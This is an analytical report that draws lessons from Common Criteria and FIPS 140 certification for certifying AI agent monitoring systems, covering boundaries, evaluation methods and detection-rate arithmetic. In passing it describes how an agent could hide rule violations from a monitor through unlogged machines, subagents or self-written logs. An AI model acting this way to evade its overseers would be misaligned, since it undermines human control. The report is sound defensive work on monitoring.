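# What Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification teach about tiered certification of AI agent monitoring

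## How graded security certification works, and what an agent monitoring system is

Security certification lets people rely on a product they cannot inspect themselves. A laboratory examines the product, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and publishes a certificate that any buyer can look up. Some programmes also assign a grade. Two of the longest-running graded programmes are Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating IT products against stated security claims, and FIPS 140, a US and Canadian standard for the components that carry out encryption. Common Criteria covers a wide range of products. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) mentions evaluations of identification schemes for household rubbish bins and of devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars, as well as the more usual firewalls and smart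 cards.

AI agents have created a similar need. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An organisation that deploys one may watch it with a monitoring system, which includes everything from the recording of the agent's activity to the means of stopping it. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether that monitoring works is in much the same position as an agency buying a firewall, because both have to rely on somebody else's examination of a product they can't take apart. This report uses "relying parties" to mean people like these, who act on a certificate without having seen the evaluation behind it.

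### One product through Common Criteria

For example, a vendor that wants to sell a router to government agencies starts by writing a Security Target. This document states which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate, what the vendor claims for that part, and what the vendor assumes about its surroundings. The part being evaluated is called the Target of Evaluation.

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the reasoning that a Security Target has to contain. It begins with a security problem, made up of threats (an attacker may try to intercept the router's traffic), assumptions (the router stands in a secure area) and any rules the owner's organisation imposes (staff archive the audit logs every seven days). The vendor then sets objectives to address this problem and divides them between the product and its surroundings.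 For example, the router must keep its traffic confidential, while the owner must train the operators. The vendor translates the product's objectives into detailed functional requirements, drawn from a catalogue with eleven classes such as security audit and cryptographic support. The objectives assigned to the surroundings remain assumptions, which the laboratory does not test.

Vendors of common product types can work from a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for one category of product. But the US scheme (a scheme is the government body that oversees laboratories and issues certificates) requires exact conformance, which means a product must meet one Protection Profile with nothing added or left out.

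The vendor next chooses and pays a laboratory to do the evaluation. The laboratory must be accredited, and it works from a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, which breaks every examination requirement into work units, the individual checks that an evaluator must carry out and write up. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes this work from experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. The evaluators unbox the router and follow the vendor's manual to put it in the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. They run the prescribed tests. In one, they present the router with a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates and check the captured network traffic to see whether the router rejects the chain for the right reason. They also search for vulnerabilities, and they record evidence for every verdict.

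The laboratory records all of this in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to the scheme, whose reviewers check the work. If they accept it, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target with a Certification Report. The technical report stays unpublished, so a relying party sees the claims and the outcome but not the full record of the examination. Other governments then recognise the certificate under a mutual arrangement. According to Sun and colleagues, the arrangement had 31 members by March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

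### One module through FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is narrower and covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption and protects the keys in devices such as phones, disk drives and postage meters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which reviews laboratory reports and issues certificates. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require encryption. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, according to its overview for users, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

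Here too the vendor contracts with an accredited laboratory, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out the sequence. In algorithm testing, the most mechanical part, testers run the module's implementation of each algorithm and compare the results with known answers. A separate validation covers the entropy source, which supplies randomness for the keys. The laboratory then tests the module as a whole against a document that states each requirement as an assertion that must be true of the module, followed by the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must perform. The laboratory must answer each step without referring back to an earlier answer. If the tester finds a fault, the vendor corrects it and resubmits.

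Once the laboratory concludes that the module conforms, it sends its report to the CMVP. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages that follow. After the fee has cleared, CMVP staff quickly check the report and tell the laboratory about any obvious problems. The report then waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do further tests, and the exchange continues until no comments remain. After a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list.

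An Intel networking module, for example, joined the review queue on 7 June 2025 and waited 250 days for review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from a project that tracks public certification records. Review took 50 days. The laboratory then spent 40 days on the comments, the CMVP needed one day for the reply, and the module reached the final stage on 14 May 2026, after 341 days. That total excludes the laboratory's own testing, which came before. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 181 modules across all stages.

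The public entry records the module version and configuration that the laboratory tested. A module stays on the active list for five years, or two if it came through a faster interim route that the CMVP opened in 2024 to reduce its backlog. The CMVP has validated over 5,000 modules since it began, and more than 1,000 of them are active.

### What the levels grade

Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. Common Criteria (2022) defines each as a package of examination requirements that includes and extends the one below.

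| Level | Official name | What the examination involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification and manuals and searches public sources for possible weaknesses. It can do so without the vendor's help. |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor hands over design information and its own test results. The product must resist an attacker of basic ability. |
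| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Testing covers more of the security functions, and the laboratory looks at controls on the development environment. The assumed attacker is the same. |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The laboratory sees a fuller design and part of the implementation, such as source code. The assumed attacker is a step stronger. |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The vendor describes the design in a semi-formal notation and builds it in a more orderly structure. The product must resist a moderately capable attacker. |
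| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The vendor adds a formal model of selected security policies. The search for vulnerabilities becomes more demanding again. |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal methods extend to the design, and the laboratory does more testing of its own. |

According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor could probably afford to reach with an existing product line, and a vendor aiming for EAL5 would normally have designed the product for it from the start. The seven levels remain in the newest edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), although the US scheme has replaced them with exact conformance.

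FIPS 140 has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade components, with no special physical protection. At Level 2, the module must show evidence of tampering, for instance through seals or coatings, and must check an operator's role. At Level 3, it must identify individual operators and erase its keys when it detects an attempt to open its covers. Level 4 requires physical protection on every side, as well as protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, so that the module can be used in an unguarded place.

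These levels apply separately to eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, self-tests and key management. Under the previous version of the standard, a module's overall level is the lowest it earns in any area, according to ICMC's *Intro to FIPS 140-2* (2015), a tutorial from the cryptographic module industry's conference. Vendors do advertise higher levels in individual areas. For example, Apple has a module in the current queue with "SL2/PHY3" in its name, meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

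So the two scales measure different things. A FIPS 140 level tells a buyer mainly what protections the module has. An EAL tells a buyer how deeply the laboratory looked at whatever protections the vendor chose to claim. A router with two security functions could hold an EAL4 certificate while a router with twenty holds EAL2, and Sun and colleagues warn that the higher number does not make the first router the more secure one. Only where two products have the same security functions do they read the higher EAL as a sign of greater security. The division is not perfectly clean, since a product has to withstand stronger attackers as its EAL rises, and one of the eleven FIPS areas concerns the vendor's development process. But a "Tier 3" label on a monitoring system would be open to both readings. It could mean that the system catches more, or that somebody examined it harder. (Whether products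 at higher levels proved safer in use is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

### Where the programmes came from

Murdoch and colleagues trace both programmes to a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, which proposed security controls for shared computers holding classified information and procedures for certifying them. The Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or "Orange Book" (1985 edition), was based on those procedures, and the National Security Agency itself evaluated products under it. Sun and colleagues date Common Criteria to 1994, when six governments began merging the Orange Book with Canadian and European criteria. FIPS 140-1 appeared in the same year, and the CMVP followed in July 1995. NIST replaced the standard with FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and FIPS 140-3 in 2019, and it planned to restrict the remaining 140-2 certificates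 to existing systems after 21 September 2026. Over this period, commercial laboratories paid by vendors took over evaluation from government staff, but governments continued to make the final decision.

### What a certificate claims

According to Patel, a Common Criteria certificate means only that an accredited laboratory used the common methodology to examine a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work.

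Suppose the imaginary router was certified with firmware version 4.2 and remote web administration switched off. An agency that switches web administration on, or installs version 4.3, is running something the laboratory never evaluated, even if the update fixes a serious flaw. The certificate also gives no assurance about features outside the boundary, which may be the ones customers use most. Certification does not mean the router is free of vulnerabilities. Similarly, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, warns that a module can conform to the standard without being secure, and leaves the operator to judge whether the protection is sufficient.

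Ware's 1970 report proposed design certification for the product, installation certification for the equipment and procedures at each site, and periodic recertification. Murdoch and colleagues class Common Criteria and FIPS 140 as design certification only. This leaves a gap for a product such as a router, which an operator can set up badly. The gap would be larger for agent monitoring, because so much of a monitoring system consists of the things an organisation connects to it and the people who answer its alerts.

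### What an agent monitoring system is

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent access to its source code and cloud account, and asks it to fix bugs overnight. The company forbids the agent to read stored passwords or change anything on the live service. A system for enforcing those rules has five stages.

The first stage is log capture, in which software records the commands the agent runs, the files it opens, the replies it gets back and, where the company keeps it, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. Anything missing from the log is unavailable to every later stage. For example, if the agent starts a job on a second machine that does not send its records back, the later stages will have no record of that job.

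The records go to the monitor, the component that reads the agent's activity and decides whether to raise an alert. It may be a set of fixed rules, such as one that flags any command touching the password store, or a second AI model that reads a stretch of activity and gives it a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. Rules are predictable and easy to test, but an agent can evade them by reaching the same file with a command the rule's author did not think of. A model can recognise such a command, but is harder to predict.

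Someone has to set the score above which the system sends an alert. If the company sets this threshold at 40, it will catch more violations than at 80 but interrupt its staff more often. In human review, a person reads the alert with the surrounding records and decides whether the agent broke a rule. Reviewers have limited hours, so the company has to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together. The last stage is intervention, which might mean pausing the agent, withdrawing its access or reversing what it did. The system can prevent harm if it holds each risky command until the monitor has cleared it, but if it only reads the logs every morning, it can only limit harm that has already happened.

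Three measures describe how well such a system detects violations. Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that reaches the monitor. The miss rate is the share of violations that reach the monitor but that it fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags.

Say the agent takes 12,500 actions in a month, of which 125 break a rule. Log capture delivers 10,000 of the actions to the monitor, so coverage is 80%. If violations are as likely to reach the log as anything else, the monitor sees 100 of them. It flags 90 and overlooks 10, a miss rate of 10%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless actions it sees, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The reviewers therefore receive 288 alerts, fewer than a third of them real. Of the 125 violations, 25 never reached the monitor and 10 got past it, so the share that the system flagged is

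coverage × (1 − miss rate) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

A vendor who advertised only the monitor's 10% miss rate would be reporting it accurately but omitting most of the system's failures.

Two assumptions in this example are generous. The first is that violations are common. If only 10 of the 10,000 recorded actions had been violations, the monitor would have flagged 9 of them along with about 200 harmless actions, and about 96% of the reviewers' alerts would have been false. The second is that violations are spread evenly across logged and unlogged activity. If most of them happened on the machine that sends no records, and only 50 of the 125 were recorded, the monitor would flag 45, or 36% of all violations, even though coverage would still be 80% and the miss rate 10%. An agent with reason to hide its violations would tend to produce this pattern, so an examiner needs to know which activity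 goes unrecorded as well as how much.

No EAL or FIPS 140 level sets a minimum for coverage or a maximum for either error rate. A FIPS 140 certificate could apply only to the encryption that protects the logs. Common Criteria could apply to more of the system, since vendors have already had intrusion-detection systems evaluated under it, and these do a comparable job on computer networks. But AI components fit the standard badly. Patel, writing in October 2026, counts them among its open problems because evaluators examine one fixed configuration at one point in time. If a monitor's vendor obtained an EAL4 certificate, a customer would know from the grade how thoroughly the laboratory had examined the monitor, but would have to read the Security Target to learn whether the vendor had claimed any particular miss rate.

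## Drawing the boundary: what the certificate covers and what it assumes

A Security Target describes the evaluated product's boundary in two lists, one of physical parts and one of the security functions those parts perform. A vendor can take a function off both lists by assuming that the product's surroundings provide it.

Suppose the vendor of the imaginary router would rather not have the laboratory examine how the router checks administrators' passwords. The vendor can have the router pass each login to the customer's staff directory and state in the Security Target that the directory will check the passwords. The router's security still depends on that check, but the laboratory no longer tests it. Patel uses a similar example and considers this the subtlest scoping error, because each such transfer may be reasonable, but enough of them together leave little to evaluate.

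A Protection Profile limits this freedom by fixing many of the requirements in advance, but for a long time few vendors used one. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier's *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* examined the Security Targets of more than 1,500 certified products and found that on average 14% conformed to a profile. The other vendors chose their own threats and assumptions, which made even two certified databases hard to compare.

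FIPS 140 instead has a cryptographic boundary. The vendor draws this line around the module and lists the ports through which data cross it. If the vendor puts a component outside the boundary, the functions it performs are not examined, and whatever it sends to the module counts only as input.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate, and promoted it heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* explains what the certificate assumed. Shapiro worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University and was developing a research system that he expected to do better, so he was not neutral. But his main evidence is a passage from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, the document Windows 2000 was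 evaluated against.

That profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to get past the security. It excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded outsiders, and it does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. Shapiro's translation for ordinary users began "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and also warned them against installing software from any developer they did not trust completely. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a further condition, that the profile applies on a network only if the whole network is under the same constraints and management. An office computer with a web browser would not have met these conditions, so few of Microsoft's customers were in the situation the certificate covered.

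One reader objected that the same profile speaks of a "moderate level of risk". In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), Shapiro replied that the word was unfortunate. He said people in the Common Criteria community tended to exaggerate the levels slightly because they feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult. A buyer who read only the sentence about moderate risk could easily have been misled.

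Shapiro conceded that this was the most complete operating-system profile then standardised, and he thought commercial Unix-like systems were no better in this respect, so Microsoft had not picked an unusually lenient profile. Requiring exact conformance would not have helped, since it would have bound Microsoft to the same assumption about friendly users. Profiles stop a vendor from choosing a boundary that suits it, but the people who write the profile can still choose a bad one.

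### The encrypted USB sticks

In the second, simpler case, a company buys encrypted USB sticks so that anyone who finds a lost one cannot read the files without the password.

SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition, a USB stick, held two certificates. The first, NIST's *Certificate #932* (2008), validated the stick's controller at FIPS 140-2 Level 2. According to SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008), the boundary contained a microcontroller, 8k of attached memory and the single connection between them. The flash memory that stores the user's files was outside it. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) describes the second, a Common Criteria certificate at EAL2 with an added requirement for handling flaws. That certificate covered the whole circuit board, including the flash memory. Neither certificate covered the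 program in which the user enters the password, which SanDisk supplied on the stick but which ran on the user's PC.

In December 2009, about three months after the second certificate, the German security firm SySS reported that it could unlock the sticks. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, quotes a description of the flaw. After a successful login, the program on the PC sent the stick a string that unlocked it. The string was the same for every password and every stick of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send the string whatever password was typed. SySS did not have to break the encryption, which used a strong 256-bit key.

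NIST first responded that the fault appeared to lie in the software authorising decryption, not in the module it had certified, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). When the article appeared, NIST had not revoked the certificates and said it was still considering whether to change its process. Verbatim, which had also sold affected sticks, said the problem was confined to the application on the PC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, while Kingston recalled three product ranges.

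NIST was right about where the boundary lay, but the certified documents also made claims about passwords that are harder to excuse. SanDisk's policy puts the chance that a random password attempt succeeds at 1 in 62⁴, or about 1 in 15 million, and says the module locks after at most 100 failures in a row. Those figures hold only if the string that reaches the chip depends on the owner's password. If every stick of the type accepts one fixed string, an attacker who knows it doesn't need to guess the password. NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008), for a Kingston module with the same hardware part number, describes its user authentication as "independent of the host software and hardware".

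The Common Criteria documents have the same problem. *SanDisk Cruzer Enterprise FIPS edition Security Target* (Leiwo and Hendrie, 2009) states that the login software is not part of the product under evaluation and that the stick itself compares the password with a stored reference. A public vulnerability record, CIRCL's *CVE-2010-0224* (2010), states instead that a program on the PC validated the password. Both could be true in a sense, if the stick did make a comparison but the PC always gave it the same thing to compare. Either way, the Security Target lists the threat that unknown software on the PC finds an additional way to reach the protected files, which is what SySS's tool did.

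A careful buyer would have had trouble spotting the gap. The Security Target lists "None" under "Assumptions", although elsewhere it makes the PC responsible for accepting only strong passwords. The Certification Report lists four items that the evaluation left out: the PC's hardware, Windows, the central management software and firmware upgrades. The login program is not among them. The report does mention in a different section that the evaluators could not exercise the login and logout functions through the programming interface.

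Later documents were more open. SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011) notes that files on the stick's built-in CD partition, where the login program had been stored, are outside the boundary and "cannot lead to a compromise of the module's security". Kingston used the same wording in a policy for a Level 3 module, adding that the validation excludes those files. This wording is only partly reassuring for a buyer, because the module's security can remain intact while a stranger reads the files on the stick.

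Another case is the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device for protecting cryptographic keys and the first product to reach FIPS 140 Level 4. Anderson and Fuloria recall in *Certification and Evaluation* that researchers extracted keys from it by attacking the software that ran on the certified hardware. They write that most of IBM's customers had not known the certificate covered only the hardware.

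### The case for a narrow boundary

It would be easy to conclude that certificates should cover everything a buyer depends on. The difficulty is that the vendor has to supply evidence for everything inside the line. Patel describes what happens when the boundary is too broad: the vendor commits itself to providing design documents and test access for, say, a third-party library it bundles but does not control, and the evaluation stalls because nobody can produce them. Patel's advice is to ask, before anything else, whether evidence exists for each thing inside the boundary. (Marketing departments and consultants often settle the scope before anyone has asked.)

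A narrow boundary also makes reuse possible. The SanDisk and Kingston certificates list the same part number and algorithm validations, so two companies could build products around one examined component. If the boundary had included each company's software and each supported version of Windows, every combination would have needed its own examination.

These are good reasons for leaving out the customer's PC, but much weaker ones for leaving out the login program. The stick could not do its job without the program, and SanDisk supplied it, so SanDisk should have been able to provide evidence about it. An evaluator who looked at what the program sent to the stick would have had a good chance of noticing that the program always sent the same thing. Including the program would still not have made the PC trustworthy, since an attacker can always modify software on a machine they control.

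This suggests judging a boundary by what the security claim depends on, rather than by whether it is narrow or broad. A component belongs inside the boundary if the claim depends on it and the vendor supplies it. If the claim depends on something the vendor does not supply, it can stay outside, but the certificate should name it and state what it has to do. The USB sticks failed the first part of this test. The Windows 2000 evaluation did better on the second, because the profile stated its assumption about users, although a buyer had to open the profile to find it.

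### What a certificate for agent monitoring could leave out

A company that sells a monitor can most easily defend a boundary drawn around the monitor itself. The laboratory feeds the monitor recorded agent activity and counts the violations it flags. The certificate then rests on assumptions about everything that happens before and after the monitor.

| Left outside | What the certificate then assumes | How this could fail |
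|---|---|---|
| Tools that write no log | Every action reaches the log | Staff give the agent a new database tool and nobody connects it to the log |
| Subagents | The agent does the work itself | The agent passes a task to a second agent, and the monitor receives the request and the answer but none of the steps between |
| The alert queue | Somebody sees each alert soon | An alert raised at 2 a.m. waits until the office opens |
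| The reviewers | They recognise a real violation | A reviewer who has closed fifty false alarms closes a true one |
| The power to stop the agent | The operator can act in time | The reviewer cannot withdraw the agent's cloud access and has to find someone who can |

The first two rows are most like the USB case. The SanDisk chip accepted a string from the PC, and nothing in the string showed whether anyone had typed the right password. A monitor similarly accepts a log without being able to determine from its contents whether it is complete.

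Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if the agent, or the team that runs it, writes the only log, no sound procedure that reads only that log can confirm the claim "every action obeyed the rules." Suppose the claim is true. An auditor would see the same log in a second history that contains one more action, a violation, which the log omits. The claim is false in that second history, so a sound procedure cannot confirm it from the log in either case.

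Digital signatures do not solve the problem, because they protect existing log entries but cannot reveal missing ones. Zhao cites an experiment with a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits become visible. When the software running an agent kept such a log about itself, the chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had introduced. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. To check coverage, an examiner would therefore need a second record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through, and would check each record for entries missing from the other. This comparison would still miss actions that avoided both records.

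Under Zhao's more general rule, anyone making a claim about an agent must state the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. For example, "Our monitor catches 90% of violations" includes none of this information.

A vendor could repeat the Windows 2000 assumption by having its monitor tested only on agents that break rules by accident, for example by misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder. The certificate would then assume a non-hostile agent, just as the profile assumed non-hostile users. That might be adequate for some deployments but not for a company worried that an agent will try to hide what it is doing, and the headline figure would look the same in both cases.

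### From the monitor's rate to the system's rate

The earlier example multiplied coverage by the share of violations the monitor flags. The full chain has two more factors, for the people and the means of stopping the agent:

end-to-end detection = coverage × flagging rate × correct review × timely action.

The flagging rate is one minus the miss rate. Correct review is the share of flagged violations that a reviewer recognises as real, and timely action is the share of those that the operator stops before the harm is done. Suppose the four values are 0.98, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. Then

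0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.67.

So the system stops about 67% of violations in time, while a certificate for the monitor alone would show a 90% detection rate. Out of 1,000 violations, 20 never reach the monitor and the monitor misses 98 more. Reviewers wrongly dismiss about 132, and the operator acts too late on about 75. With these numbers, the largest loss is in human review, which the narrow certificate does not cover. If the vendor improved the monitor until it flagged 95%, the certified figure would rise by five points and the system's figure by about four, to 71%.

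The numbers are invented, but the multiplication is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the stage before. The flagging rate must be the rate among violations that reached the monitor, the review rate among violations the monitor flagged, and so on. The stages do not need to be independent. Coverage here means the share of violations that reach the monitor, which can be lower than the share of all activity that does, as in the earlier example.

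Multiplying figures from separate tests can overstate or understate how well the whole chain performs. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of real violations when a laboratory tests them in a quiet room with a handful of alerts, but 85% when they face the usual queue of false alarms. Using the laboratory's figure gives 75% for the whole chain instead of 67%.

Now suppose that half of all violations are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 80% of the subtle ones, and reviewers recognise all the blatant ones and 70% of the subtle ones. Tested separately on the full set, the two stages score 90% and 85%, which multiply to 76.5%. Together they actually catch 78%, because the monitor misses some of the subtle violations and so passes reviewers an easier mix than the full set. The error is small here, but an examiner could avoid it by sending test violations through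 the whole system and counting how many the operator stops.

The formula also describes a single path. If the system blocks some commands without waiting for a reviewer, those violations skip the review stage and need their own calculation. A second monitor would add another path, and the examiner would have to avoid counting the same violation twice.

A monitor's vendor cannot supply evidence about its customers' reviewers, so some of these factors will have to stay outside a product certificate. The certificate could still give the values it assumes for them: the monitor flags 90% of the violations it receives, and the whole system stops 67% of all violations, assuming 98% coverage, 85% correct review and 90% timely action. A customer could check these numbers against its own records, which it could not do with a phrase like "well-managed". If only 70% of violations reached the monitor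 at its site, and the other values held, the customer could calculate that its own system would stop about 48%.

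## Examining documents and examining behaviour

Once the vendor and the laboratory have settled the boundary, the evaluators examine what lies inside it, both by reading the vendor's documentation and by running the product. A product can pass either kind of examination and still misbehave.

### What the evaluators read

The imaginary router's vendor supplies a functional specification, which describes every interface to the router's security functions. The evaluators check these interfaces against the claims in the Security Target. They also check the setup guidance for administrators and the records that link the firmware on the test bench to the version number on the certificate.

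According to Patel, a vendor may assemble the specification from datasheets, so it explains what the router is for but not what its interfaces do. The laboratory then sends it back, sometimes repeatedly, until the evaluators can use it.

Guidance gets a more practical check, because the evaluators have to follow it themselves. Patel mentions missing steps, menus that the vendor renamed two firmware versions ago, and wrong turns that end in a factory reset. Some settings don't survive a restart, so the evaluators restart the device and check that it still enforces them. Even good guidance may go unread. Vendors tend to put the instructions for the evaluated configuration in a separate supplement, and an administrator can run the router for years without knowing that the supplement exists. (Patel would like devices to have a command that reports whether they are in that configuration.)

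FIPS 140-3 similarly combines reading documents and code with running the product. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the standard's checks into those that rely on the vendor's documents, those that require the tester to inspect source code, and those that require the tester to run the module. One document check only confirms that a required set of documents is complete. Celi and colleagues say that checks of this type look for the presence of the appropriate text, and that later tests and reviews establish whether the text is accurate. That makes them easy to automate. Under the design that NIST and its partners were developing in 2024, software would mark some of these checks as passed as soon as it found a reference to the required information. Checks that involve running the module are more demanding. In one, the tester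 enters a key as an authorised user, and then confirms that the module refuses the same key from an unauthorised user.

Reading a product's source code or documents can uncover flaws that running the product would miss. A tester could try passwords for years without finding a hidden administrator account that a single line of source code would reveal. But the device itself may differ from both the code and the documents, and reading them would not show the difference.

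### Twelve claimed, nine found

In Patel's simplest example of such a difference, a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites, the named sets of algorithms that two devices can agree to use for an encrypted connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time, and nine connections succeed.

Any check that only compared documents with each other could have overlooked the three missing suites. Patel says false claims like these are rarely deliberate. The vendor may have copied the Security Target from an earlier product, or written it from a specification sheet before the final firmware existed. In some cases the feature exists, but following the vendor's own instructions for the evaluated configuration turns it off. The example describes general laboratory practice rather than a named product, because evaluators owe their clients confidentiality.

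Critics used to say that evaluators would miss this sort of thing. In 2007, Alan Paller, research director at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GCN, a magazine for government IT staff, that evaluators did not test products at all. "You are testing the paperwork," he said. Jonathan Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 evaluation, made the complaint more carefully to the same magazine. He argued that even the higher levels required a rigorous match between code and specification but no search for bugs, so a buyer could trust the specification but not the implementation.

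Laboratories test the product itself at every EAL, so Paller's charge was too strong, but it did point to a real weakness. According to Patel, the vendor writes the test plan in an EAL evaluation, and the laboratory measures coverage against the vendor's functional specification. If the specification omits an interface, the tests can omit it too without lowering the measured coverage.

Today's Protection Profiles largely remove this weakness. Each requirement comes with test steps that the laboratory must carry out, whatever the vendor's plan contains, and the cipher-suite count is one of them. The steps are public, so a vendor can run them before paying a laboratory to do so. The criticism that nobody tests the product no longer applies to products evaluated this way, though it is harder to say how much of the product the tests cover.

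### What the standard leaves undefined

In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) looked for gaps in the text of Common Criteria. They took the claim that users want a certificate to support, roughly that the product correctly implements enough protection to minimise risk, and mapped how the standard's requirements were meant to support it. Graydon then criticised the resulting argument step by step and checked which problems were in the standard. Of 173 possible issues, 52 had been introduced by the mapping. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and the other 33 were mostly vague wording.

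One of the vague words was "tested". At EAL3 to EAL5, the vendor has to show that it has tested every interface to the security functions, but the standard did not define "tested". The companion methodology required only that each interface appear in the coverage analysis with tests mapped to it. A vendor could meet that with one easy test per interface. The standard also did not require a vendor to measure how much of the code its tests ran. Aviation software standards do require this, even for less critical software, and Graydon and Kelly thought it practical from about EAL3.

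Another gap was between the source code and the product. At EAL4 and above, the laboratory receives source code from which the vendor could build the product, but Graydon and Kelly pointed out that this does not show that the vendor did so. If the vendor used different code, the evaluators have not reviewed the program that customers will install.

A single analyst without particular expertise in security found the 121 issues in a 2009 version of the standard. The analysis deliberately set aside the companion methodology, which fills some of the gaps, and did not trace any issue to a faulty product. The total therefore should not be treated as a score, and the individual examples are more useful. A scheme for agent monitoring that required vendors to have "tested" their monitors against each type of violation would repeat the problem in the first example.

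### Nine kinds of failure

Patel starts from the laboratory's work rather than the standard's text, and sorts recurring failures into nine classes that follow the order of an evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor draws the boundary too widely or too narrowly, or assigns too many functions to the surroundings. |
| Conformance to a profile | The product lacks something the profile demands, such as local storage for audit logs. |
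| Coverage of requirements | The product does not do what the Security Target claims. |
| Evidence | The documents or test records do not support the verdict. |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about libraries and chips that it did not build and cannot fully describe. |
| Functional testing | The tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies. |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a much deeper search for flaws than the laboratory carried out. |
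| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the evaluated configuration, or the configuration does not last. |
| After certification | The product and its settings change while the certificate stays the same. |

Patel attributes seven of these to decisions that a product team controls, most of them made before it hires a laboratory. Patel considers the exceptions, vulnerability analysis and change after certification, to be weaknesses of the evaluation model itself.

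The list shows what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, such as how many certified routers have three missing cipher suites. Patel's experience comes from a single laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claims about frequency. Public documents are enough to establish five of the classes. For coverage of requirements, evidence, functional testing and guidance, which matter most here, they only corroborate what Patel describes from practice. Still, the mechanisms are believable, and an evaluator is well placed to see them.

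### Where the tests get thin

A profile with prescribed tests has a test for every requirement, but Patel argues that some of these functional tests exercise the product much more thoroughly than others.

A router may have to both accept and start encrypted connections with other machines. To test how it accepts them, the evaluator connects from a computer with all the test tools installed and can vary one detail at a time. To test how it starts them, the evaluator depends on whatever commands the router offers. Patel describes evaluators copying their tools onto the device to make this second kind of test possible. The certificate records a pass for both kinds of test.

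Failures can be even harder to produce. A router may be required to refuse to start if a self-test fails, but there may be no way to make the self-test fail from outside. The vendor then supplies a special build with a switch that causes the failure, and the laboratory tests that build instead of the one customers will receive. The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time. A router might handle session resumption and certificate revocation correctly when each is tested separately, but no step covers what happens when it resumes an old session whose digital certificate has since been revoked.

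Security requirements often describe something that must not happen, so evaluators spend much of their time attempting forbidden things. A refused attempt can leave ambiguous evidence. When an evaluator logs in to a router with the right password, a recording of the network traffic shows a working session. After a wrong password, the recording shows an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection. This shows that the router refused the login but not why, and a router whose login program had crashed might leave a similar recording. The verdict therefore rests partly on the evaluator's notes. Patel recommends that products log a reason for each refusal.

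A monitoring system has a similar problem. A monitor that flags a recording of an agent reading a password file may have recognised the forbidden action, or it may have reacted to an incidental detail, such as an account name that appears only in test recordings. An examiner could pair each violation with a harmless recording that is as similar as possible, with the same account and the same kind of command but a permitted file. If the monitor flags both, its alert on the violation does not show that it can recognise the forbidden action.

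### Tests with known answers

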